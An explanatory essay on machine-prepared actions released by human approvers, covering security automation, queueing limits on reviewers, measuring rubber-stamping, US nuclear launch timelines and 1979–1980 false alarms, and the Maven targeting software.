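# Machine-Prepared Actions Released by a Human: Time Saved and the Risk of Rubber-Stamping

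## What it means to stage an action and leave the release to a human

Some automated systems plan a response to an event, aim it at a target, prepare it to run, and then wait for a person to order it. Designers use this arrangement in nuclear command, air operations, network security and AI tools that write code. They want to keep a human in charge while removing most of the delay that human approval usually causes.

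*Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial by the security software company LimaCharlie, gives an example from network security. A monitoring program detects that mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, has started on an office computer. It posts a message in the security team's chat channel that names the computer and the tool, with buttons to approve or deny isolating the machine. The software already holds the machine's identifier and the command, so when an analyst clicks Approve, it cuts the computer off from the network without further work. If nobody clicks within ten minutes, the software treats the request as denied and only tags the computer for monitoring. The company includes the approval step because an administrator, or a team hired to test the defences, may be running the tool legitimately, and isolating a working server by mistake is disruptive.

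The isolation command in this example is a staged action, a response that is fully prepared but will not happen until a human orders it. The click is the release, the human act that lets a staged action go ahead. In other settings the release is a code or a spoken order. The analyst is the approver, the person who can release or refuse a staged action. The power to refuse has to be real. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

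### If the human does nothing

Two other designs can look much like staging but differ in what happens if the human does nothing. A staged action waits until a human releases it. In a veto window, the system acts after a set time unless a human stops it. Under pre-authorization, a human approves a rule in advance, perhaps months earlier, and the system acts whenever the rule's conditions are met, without asking anyone to approve the particular case.

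One setting can determine whether an action is staged or only subject to a veto window. According to LimaCharlie's *Feedback*, the reference page for the feature that sends the approval messages, an administrator who sets a deadline must also choose whether an unanswered request counts as "denied" (staging) or "approved" (a veto window). The analyst sees the same two buttons either way, with a short note about what will happen at the deadline. The shortest deadline the software accepts is 60 seconds, so a request sent overnight, with nobody at the desk, could be approved after one minute without human review, which makes the action effectively pre-authorized.

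If the analyst is absent, treating silence as a no leaves an attacker free to carry on, while treating it as a yes lets a mistaken action through. Which is worse depends on the action, because a laptop can be reconnected in a moment but a launched missile can't be taken back. Real systems also mix the designs. In the mimikatz example, isolating the computer is staged, but the milder step of tagging it for 24 hours is pre-authorized, because it follows a denial or a timeout automatically. The tutorial also suggests an extension that begins as a staged action and becomes a veto window, in which an unanswered request goes to management with a shorter deadline, after which the software isolates the computer on its own.

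Researchers usually place such designs on a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built the scale into a broader framework. At level 1 the human does everything. The descriptions of levels 4 to 7 here follow slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft. At level 4 the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. At level 5 the computer performs the action it selected if the human approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless the human stops it within a given time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Staged actions are therefore at level 5, veto windows at level 6, and pre-authorization at level 7 or above, depending on how much the human is told afterwards.

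A single number leaves out a good deal, though. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions that a machine can take over, each at its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Two systems may both wait for a click, but one may show the approver the raw evidence and the other only a one-line summary that the machine wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, stresses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that by the time a suggestion reaches a person, the system has already made a series of smaller choices about which data matter and what follows from them. Human-factors researchers also disagree about how well such scales predict what operators do in complex workplaces, so it is best to treat the levels as labels.

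### Where the time goes

Dividing a response into five steps helps show what staging saves. The first is to assess what has happened and whether it may call for a response. The second is to prepare a specific action. In the third, a person or system reaches the approver, who makes a decision in the fourth. In the fifth, the order goes out and people or machines carry it out. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides a nuclear decision into three phases: situation assessment, the development and evaluation of courses of action, and direction of the force.

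The times below are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Step | Minutes without staging | Minutes with staging |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 5 | 5 |
| Preparation | 15 | 1 |
| Reaching the approver | 4 | 0.5 |
| Decision | 3 | 3 |
| Transmission and execution | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 35 | 17.5 |

Staging halves the total time. It cuts the middle three rows, which together make up the authorization latency, by about 80 percent, from 22 minutes to 4.5. Authorization latency is the time between recognising that a response may be needed and having a valid order to carry it out. A supplier could truthfully advertise either reduction, so anyone making a claim about speed needs to state which interval it refers to.

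Authorization latency has two parts. Preparation time, spent working out the action and bringing it to the approver, drops from 19 minutes to 1.5. Decision time, when the approver judges the proposal, stays at 3. Even if preparation took no time, the total could not fall below 16 minutes, because assessment would still take 5 minutes, decision 3, and transmission and execution together 8. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the job.

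In the example, better staging could save at most another 1.5 minutes. Anyone who wants to save more has to look elsewhere, most obviously to the approver. Before staging, the approver's decision took 3 of the 22 minutes of authorization latency, or about 14 percent, and it now takes two-thirds of the latency that remains. Hurrying the approver from three minutes to thirty seconds would save 2.5 minutes, more than any further improvement in preparation could.

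The table also assumes, generously, that three minutes of review produces the same quality of judgement with or without staging. Without staging, the people who spend 15 minutes building a proposal learn the case as they go, and the approver can question them about it. With staging, the approver may first see the case when the button appears. If the approver then needs seven minutes to reach the same understanding, staging saves 13.5 minutes rather than 17.5.

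### The approver's queue

Staging can also increase the number of proposals, since a machine that prepares one in a minute can prepare 60 in an hour. At three minutes a decision, one approver can handle 20 an hour. Suppose the staff produced 10 proposals an hour before staging, which kept the approver busy half the time, and the machine now produces 60. Either 40 an hour pile up, or the approver has only a minute for each, including the time to open and read the message.

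*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, uses Little's law from queueing theory to argue that a backlog without limit means a delay without limit. Under this law, the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. In the example, 40 proposals are waiting after the first hour and the approver clears 20 an hour, so a new arrival waits two hours. After only about nine minutes at the higher rate, the wait is already long enough to cancel the whole 17.5-minute saving.

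Waits become serious even before the approver is overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI output as a queue with a single server and random arrivals, for which the average wait is

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here u is the share of the approver's time in use, s is the average time per decision, and v measures how much decision times vary (zero if they are all equal). If every decision takes three minutes, the average wait is 1.5 minutes at 10 proposals an hour, 13.5 minutes at 18, and 28.5 minutes at 19, which is more than staging saved. At 20 or more an hour, the formula no longer applies because the wait keeps growing as long as proposals keep coming at that rate.

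The variability term matters because mistakes return as repair work, and an occasional long repair delays everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo give the example of a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI assistance, it takes half an hour of review, but 15 percent of the outputs come back for repair. The assisted version averages about 51 minutes of human time, yet it produces longer waits unless the manual team was already busy more than about three-quarters of the time. An approver who lets bad proposals through to keep the queue moving may therefore be making it longer.

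An organisation can avoid the pile-up by adding approvers. Three could only just keep up with 60 proposals an hour, so it would need at least four to have any slack. It can also send them fewer proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the load per reviewer and, when work exceeds the limit, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority AI agents or bringing in more people. It would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, in effect moving them from staging to pre-authorization. LimaCharlie's example uses a cruder filter, sending at most one isolation request per computer per hour. This stops a program that keeps restarting from flooding the channel, but a second password-stealing tool on the same machine may not trigger a new request within the hour.

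If management does none of this, the approver will probably spend less time on each proposal. It would be a mistake to put that down to laziness. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model a perfectly rational reviewer does it, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. The reviewer glances at each draft, forms a rough estimate of the chance that it is wrong, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds

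threshold = t / (k × L)

where t is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time in added delay, k is how quickly checking uncovers errors, and L is the loss if an error gets through. A busier queue raises t and with it the threshold. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold climbs from about 11 percent to about 33 percent. The reviewer then waves through drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, at exactly the time when more of them are wrong. This is a result about a model with chosen numbers, and nobody has measured those thresholds in a real office. The direction of the effect depends much less on the numbers.

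Management can also deliberately push people the same way. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian system that generated debt notices between 2016 and 2019 by matching tax records against welfare claims. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but internal targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without a proper check.

### Measuring rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approval that hardly depends on whether the proposal is good or bad. This definition is more useful than the looser sense of any approval that seems too quick, because it can be tested. An evaluator can test for it by taking a set of proposals of known quality and comparing the share of bad ones that the approver releases with the share of good ones. If the two rates are close, the approver adds little beyond delay.

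A high overall approval rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose three approvers each see 1,000 proposals, 900 good and 100 bad.

| Approver | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| B | 855 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 90% |
| C | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

A makes no mistakes. B stops just over half of the bad proposals. C approves 90 percent of good and bad proposals alike, which is no better than refusing a tenth of them at random. A manager who looked only at the last column could not tell the three approvers apart. A low approval rate doesn't show care either, since an approver who refuses half of all proposals at random is no better than C at telling good from bad.

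Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two things that an approval rate mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, explains the two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting anything. d′ is the rejection rate for bad proposals minus the rate for good ones, after both rates are converted into distances on a normal curve. B's d′ is about 1.8, and C's is exactly zero.

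Telling approvers to be stricter moves their criterion, so they refuse more bad proposals but also more good ones. Only better information, more time or more skill is likely to raise their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell bad proposals from good ones. An organisation that responds to an accident by demanding more refusals may get them without better judgement.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of paired figures that the test calls for, drawn from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own first judgement, people adopted it 34 percent of the time if it was correct and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. They mostly kept their own judgement, and the gap is only 14 points, so their decisions depended little on the quality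 of the advice. An approver who starts from the machine's proposal usually has no earlier judgement to defend, and may not resist the machine as often.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who solved reasoning problems with an AI's prediction and a written explanation agreed with correct predictions 84.2 percent of the time and recovered from wrong ones 16.2 percent of the time. Recovering meant reaching the right answer, whereas someone approving a staged action only has to refuse a bad one. Participants working alone got only 24.6 percent of the problems right, so some who had the AI's help may have rejected its wrong answer and then chosen another wrong one. They may therefore have accepted fewer than 83.8 percent of the wrong predictions.

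In everyday operation, it is hard to know which proposals were bad. If one in a hundred is bad, an approver who handles 20 an hour meets one every five hours and may never learn which it was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known-bad items and replays of near misses in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. For cases from past records, evaluators first take ample time to establish the right answer, then compare it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The framework also tracks approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule the machine. Those numbers are easy to collect and can give early warning, but they have the same weakness as the overall approval rate. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

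Rubber-stamping is a pattern in an approver's decisions, and it can have several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person clicks the button. Other causes are overload and fear of being blamed for overruling a system that later turns out to be right. Training may help with automation bias, but it will do little for an approver who has to review 60 proposals an hour.

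### Proposals that go out of date

Even an attentive approver can release a stale proposal, which is a staged action that was right when prepared but no longer fits the facts. In LimaCharlie's example, the request contains the computer's identity and the suspicious file's name as recorded at detection. Once a human approves the request, the sample code isolates the computer without checking it again. Ten minutes leaves little time for the facts to change, but if an administrator sets no deadline, LimaCharlie keeps a request open for seven days. By then, the security team may have cleaned the computer and put it back to work.

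The remedy is revalidation, which means checking a staged action against current facts just before release. A machine can often do this in seconds for facts it can observe, such as whether the suspicious program is still running. A person has to recheck any facts the machine's sensors do not cover, which uses up some of the time that staging saved.

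## Nuclear launch plans and the minutes left to the president

In the US nuclear system, the staged action is a nuclear strike and the approver is the president, who alone can order one. Strategic Command (StratCom), the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, prepares plans for possible strikes and keeps revising them. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the plans in a satchel known as the football. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president can choose from a book of prepared plans for certain targets or, if time permits, ask StratCom for an alternative.

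*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) estimates that a preplanned option would take only minutes to execute, while a newly designed one could take hours or days. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for the Minuteman, the land-based US missile, and later co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, so he wrote as both an insider and a campaigner.

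The weapons are ready too. As many as 400 Minuteman missiles stand in silos with crews on duty. They normally point at the open ocean, but their memory already holds targets in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Blair compares switching to those targets with changing a television channel. Submarines on patrol can also fire at short notice, but bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime and take 12 to 24 hours to load. These forces differ in alert posture, meaning how far commanders have readied them in advance and so how soon they can act on an order.

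Even the launch order is partly written before the president decides. Officers in the Pentagon's war room listen to the president's conference with advisers and start preparing the message as they hear which way the conversation is going.

### From the first warning to the launch

Missiles fired from the other side of the world would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about 15. Blair gives times for most of the steps that have to happen before the missiles arrive.

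Once satellites and radars detect a launch, early-warning crews have three minutes to give a preliminary view on whether North America is under attack. If the threat looks real, officers connect the president with senior advisers over a secure line, and the StratCom commander explains the options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations this briefing may last only 30 seconds. The president may then face pressure to decide in six minutes or less.

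To release the strike, the president names an option and gives a code from a card known as the biscuit. Checking the code takes a few seconds and confirms only that the speaker is the president, not that the attack is real or that the chosen option suits it. The war room then sends a message shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and starting time, and includes a code to unlock the weapons and another that the crews compare with one in their safe. Sending the message takes a couple of minutes, and the Minuteman crews need a little more than a minute for their checklist.

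All 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. StratCom could try to send a termination order, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

With the shortest briefing and the longest decision, Blair's figures add up to 14.5 minutes: 3 for the first assessment, 0.5 for the briefing, 6 for the decision and 5 for the launch. The 15-minute warning of a submarine attack would leave only half a minute to detect the enemy launch and reach the president. A 30-minute warning would leave about 15 minutes.

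The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates two to three minutes at best.

| Estimate | What the president does in that time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Absorbs the information, reviews the options and decides | Under 10 |
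| Blair | Deliberates and decides after the briefing | 6 or less |
| Lewis | Weighs the options and considers alternatives | 2 to 3 at best |

The figures differ partly because only the first includes the briefing, but mostly because each author sets aside a different amount of time for what other people must do. Lewis starts from a 30-minute flight and subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles before the warheads land. If that leaves two or three minutes, the other steps must take about 27 minutes. Allowing five of those for the launch, as Blair does, leaves about 22 for detection and assessment, whereas Blair's crews have three minutes for their first verdict. Lewis and Blair therefore disagree mainly about how long it takes to be sure of an attack, and much less about how fast a president can think.

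The first two figures are also upper limits, so all three could be true of the same emergency. None of them comes from timing a president during a real attack. Lewis himself put the window at four minutes in the title of a 2016 article.

Assumptions about the launch crews matter just as much. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified government records, describes an old study by the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in which analysts allowed 11 minutes for the crews to receive, check and carry out an order, plus four for decoding and transmission. Those 15 minutes would take up the whole warning time for a submarine attack and leave the president no time to decide. Blair told the Archive that the 11-minute figure was a mistake and that the crews of the early 1970s needed three minutes at most. Eleven minutes may have been the standard a few years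 earlier.

The president may also have fewer advisers than the plan assumes. According to Blair, key advisers were often not notified in time during exercises and real incidents in the decade before 2018. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left only the StratCom commander to brief the president. Nobody besides the president has to consent to a launch, and the defence secretary cannot block one.

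### The charge that the procedure favours launching

Blair argues that these procedures push a president towards approving a launch, and calls this "jamming" the president. The president can in principle refuse or wait, but everyone below works through checklists, with "very high expectations in all quarters" that approval will follow at once.

According to General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, official policy assumed that the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks and then retaliate. Operational planners never accepted that, and they built a system for launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Butler said this system "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair adds that waiting looked so unattractive to the planners because an attack could destroy much of the silo force and the communications needed to command the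 rest.

Formally, a president's silence means no, just as an unanswered request leaves the office computer connected under LimaCharlie's default. But in a real attack, waiting becomes riskier by the minute, because the missiles that the president does not launch may soon be destroyed. The president therefore faces something close to a deadline, even though the missiles will stay unlaunched indefinitely without an order.

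Butler ran these forces, so his testimony deserves weight, although it describes the Cold War system. Blair maintains that the pressure continued after the Cold War. President Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launching after a warning and to find more time for decisions, yet nuclear exercises still included the jamming. Nobody can test for rubber-stamping by comparing a president's answers to true and false alarms because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, officers identified every past false missile warning before it became a presidential decision. The charge of rubber-stamping is therefore based on how the procedure works and how people rehearse it.

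One way to relieve the time pressure is to involve the president sooner. StratCom's officers sometimes start the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, or even before a missile has been launched. This gives the president more time but weaker evidence, and an approver in that position isn't obviously better placed to judge. Blair notes that even the most serious Cold War false alarms did not reach the president, whereas on several occasions in the decade before 2018 presidents heard about threats that were still ambiguous.

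Blair would rather remove the cause by scrapping the silo missiles, giving up launch on warning and relying on submarines, which can wait months for an order. More time would not help with a president who wants to strike first without good reason. For that case, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose requiring the defence secretary to confirm that the order came from the president and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Blair considers this one of the stronger proposals but warns that the legal check could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers work out firm guidelines beforehand.

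### The case for keeping a fast launch

In 2018 Congress asked for an independent study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses carried it out for the Pentagon. They interviewed 33 specialists, including retired StratCom commanders, then held a workshop and two table-top exercises to test their ideas. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

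They argue that the president and advisers can go back and forth between the first two phases, assessing the situation and weighing courses of action, whereas the usual picture is a straight line from warning to launch. A course of action is a proposed military plan for which forces do what, when and against what. The third phase, directing the force, may never come, because a launch is only one possible outcome.

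They also think the president would have to decide within minutes only in exceptional cases, mainly if an enemy tried to destroy US nuclear forces or their command system in one massive attack. They consider this the least likely of the extreme cases. A more likely case is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon and the president must decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. That decision could take hours or days. In a third case, the president would be deciding whether to destroy enemy weapons before they are used, and the time available would depend on how clear the warning was.

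Chambers and colleagues describe four ways to relieve the pressure. The first is to gain time, chiefly by watching for signs of an attack before any missile is launched. Even perfect launch detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time limits the warning.

The second is to use the available time better. Most senior advisers have hardly practised this kind of decision, so the study recommends regular exercises, a crisis handbook and more reliable conference lines. It also supports a visual display, which the military was already developing, to help the president grasp the situation quickly. The display would have to be simple enough to read in a hurry and detailed enough not to mislead, and it would be hard to keep up to date during an attack.

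The third is to reduce the need for haste. If enough weapons and communication links can survive an attack, the president loses less by waiting. Conventional weapons that can hit the same targets quickly would also help in some cases.

The fourth is to remove the option of a fast launch, for example by altering the missiles so that crews would need many hours or days to make them ready. Supporters call this de-alerting. It would use hardware to guarantee the president time to decide, much as a law could by setting a minimum.

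Chambers and colleagues reject the fourth approach. They argue that Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming attack if hundreds of US missiles might launch before Russian warheads arrive. Crews would have to make a de-alerted force ready again in a crisis, and Russia might attack before they finished. Crews would also lose practice. Chambers and colleagues give weight to an error that critics of fast launch discuss less, in which a president hesitates over a true warning and the enemy strikes again.

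Both sides want forces and communications that could survive an attack, but they disagree about what the ability to launch the silo missiles within minutes adds to that. Chambers and colleagues themselves regard the submarines at sea as highly survivable and see few circumstances in which launching the silo missiles on warning would make sense. This supports their view that a president could usually wait, but it also weakens the case for keeping the option to launch quickly. That case then depends largely on the doubt the option creates in Moscow.

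The United States has long been deliberately unclear about whether it would launch on warning. Under a directive from President Reagan, published by the National Security Archive, the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would keep Soviet planners uncertain. It is hard to measure how much this deters anyone. In 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued that warning systems were not good enough to justify a rapid launch and that the missiles would in any case hit empty Soviet silos.

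Chambers and colleagues come close to agreeing with Blair about how the conference is conducted. They warn that its procedures should not pressure the president into a decision or encourage the use of nuclear weapons. They also report that officials had made the scripts more conversational and "less interrogative", and that training now focused less on a massive attack. The earlier scripts probably did put pressure on the president, since officials would otherwise have had little reason to make these changes.

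### More options in 2026

The latest changes concern the president's nuclear options. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon was planning in August to revise its guidance on nuclear use to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a StratCom conference that officials wanted to offer the president "credible, rational nuclear options". Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony from Colby in September that the Pentagon was increasing the options available. Neither account mentions a change in who can order a launch or how quickly a launch would follow the order.

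A longer list of prepared strikes could help in a regional war, where the president might have hours to compare them and would otherwise have to wait for planners to design a smaller strike. In an attack that leaves the president six minutes, a longer list adds options to explain in a briefing that may last 30 seconds.

The review may also give a president less reason to hurry. The Arms Control Association cites an NBC News report that the Pentagon will put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can be used. That mission is one of the three reasons for speed that Chambers and colleagues list.

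### The false alarms of June 1980

Declassified records show how the system responded to false warnings. In 1980 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and passed its results to other command centres, including the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The fullest official account is the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a 7 June memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

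Early on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two missiles approaching from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It routinely did this even when the data were ambiguous, so that an attack would not catch the bombers on the ground. SAC's commander later told the crews to shut down the engines but stay aboard, according to a White House fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Pentagon (Brzezinski, 1980).

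Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the false data reached the Pentagon's command centre, whose screen began to show 200. The duty officer there called a conference. A little later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles, all supposedly already landed. The officer raised the conference to the level at which participants assess a possible threat to the country, and asked NORAD for its judgement.

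Meanwhile, two flying command posts were preparing for nuclear war. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the aircraft from which the president could command the forces automatically began its emergency procedure and taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. The Pacific Command's aircraft did take off, 26 minutes after the first false display, according to the chronology in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980).

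NORAD concluded that there was no attack because none of the satellites or radars had detected one. The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memorandum to Carter, Brown (1980) stressed that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. That may well be true, but the formal alert lasted longer than a Soviet missile would have needed to cross the ocean, so people can evidently know that an alarm is probably false and still not be willing to call it off.

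The error came from a small computer that passed NORAD's data to the other centres. It should have sent only zeros when there were no missiles to report, but it had begun replacing some of them at random with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false attack. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that Brown later admitted engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and that Carter put an exclamation mark beside this admission.

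NORAD changed its software to catch the error, but the change did not work. On 6 June, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's screen showed six and a backup centre's showed 2,020. SAC again had crews go to their aircraft and start the engines. This time a conference met within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, according to the Department of Defense. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's command aircraft did not move. SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

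NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command centres kept a telephone line open to compare what they saw. Under new alert rules, according to Budura, SAC would no longer ready its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in a warning or SAC received sensor data directly. This is a form of revalidation before the preparatory steps as well as before the launch. If the rule had been in force in June, it should have kept SAC from starting any engines in response to either alarm.

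The new rule required confidence in a warning before SAC raised its bombers' readiness, which somewhat increased the risk that crews would still be in their quarters when a true warning came. Brown had told Carter that SAC had to raise readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely, because the bombers now waited on the ground, whereas in earlier decades some had always been airborne.

Brown drew comfort from the episode because people had caught the machine's mistake. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the National Security Archive's summary that the same error during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have led officers to launch the bombers, or worse. He also thinks officials who blamed a cheap chip avoided asking how they had designed the command system.

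An earlier alarm gives some support to that worry. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live warning display. The Archive quotes an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, in which Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who would have briefed Carter, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation and was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. The safeguards worked a minute before he planned to call Carter, when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

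About five weeks earlier, Odom had taken a similar call, also a false alarm, about a single submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### Preparations that officers can reverse

"Nothing irreversible was done," Brown told Carter about the June alarms. The memorandum describes the engine starts as measures to keep aircraft from being trapped on the ground, and says they did not amount to even the start of a retaliatory attack. SAC's controller did not ask the president before sounding the alarm, since standing procedures already authorized the preparatory steps and only a nuclear strike had to wait for a release.

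This division is sensible as long as the pre-authorized steps can be undone with little loss. Starting an engine needlessly wastes some fuel and interrupts the crew's sleep, but waiting for the president's approval to start it could mean losing the aircraft.

According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the United States cut back that authority at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. If contact with them failed and nuclear explosions were under way, a small crew in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter still required humans to release the orders, but the crew could know very little about the wider situation.

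The type of weapon also affects how late a commander can call off an attack. According to the National Security Archive, analysts for the National Security Council noted around 1960 that a commander could recall bombers after take-off but not missiles. They therefore doubted that US doctrine would allow anyone to launch missiles on a warning alone. Even take-off is only a preparatory step for a bomber, with hours of flight left in which to discover a mistake, whereas a mistake with a missile has to be caught before launch.

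Yet a step that the US can easily reverse may look threatening to another country. After the alarm of November 1979, when US fighters and the president's command aircraft took off, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that top US officials had not known about the alert especially worried Brezhnev. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see a US alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. According to the National Security Archive, a defence official would not rule out this chain reaction and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

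Such a reaction could begin after the original mistake had been found. NORAD had already judged the 3 June warning false when the Pacific Command's aircraft took off, and the plane stayed up for several hours. A rule tied its launch to the calling of a conference, so it went ahead regardless of what the participants had learned. An observer who saw only the aircraft could not have known that the alarm was over.

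De-alerting has the same difficulty. If forces need a day to become ready, they cannot be launched within minutes, but an opponent may see the preparations begin and fear an attack. Forces that are always ready need few visible preparations in a crisis but give the president little time. Submarines avoid much of this dilemma because they are already at sea and hard to find. As a further safeguard against a mistaken order, Blair writes, they would surface to confirm any order that arrived without an earlier rise in alert.

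## Air strikes prepared by software: the Maven Smart System and the DASH trials

Officers running an air campaign may have to approve or reject hundreds of proposed strikes in a day. The US military prepares many of these proposals with software called the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video using AI. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

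Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

CSIS pieced the workflow together from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and a 2026 book by the reporter Katrina Manson. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, fed the program from 179 data sources. The first step is detection, in which computer-vision models search drone and satellite images for objects such as tanks and aircraft and draw a yellow box around each possible target. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals. A person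 then decides whether the model has labelled the object in the yellow box correctly.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the army's 18th Airborne Corps used a program to scan satellite images for targets. The program identified a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm that it was a target. When they did, the program sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

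Before a correctly labelled tank becomes a target, someone has to select the detection and nominate it, and others have to judge whether a strike would be lawful and worth a weapon. The software supplies the location, the images and a map of what else is nearby. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes soldiers filtering the candidates down to lawful targets, ranking them by priority and assigning them to firing units.

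For each target, an algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs, and then picks one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the program can also draft a course of action with the direction of attack and the munitions.

At this point the strike is a staged action. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user orders it from the same screen. In practice someone else may approve it, because the software also sends requests up the chain of command. Probasco notes that the software adapts its screens to each person's role and security clearance, so the operator who builds a request and the commander who approves it may see different amounts of evidence.

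After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensors, and analysts judge the damage. Klare writes that the program can read their reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If an analyst wrongly reports that a radar survived, the program may therefore list it for a second strike.

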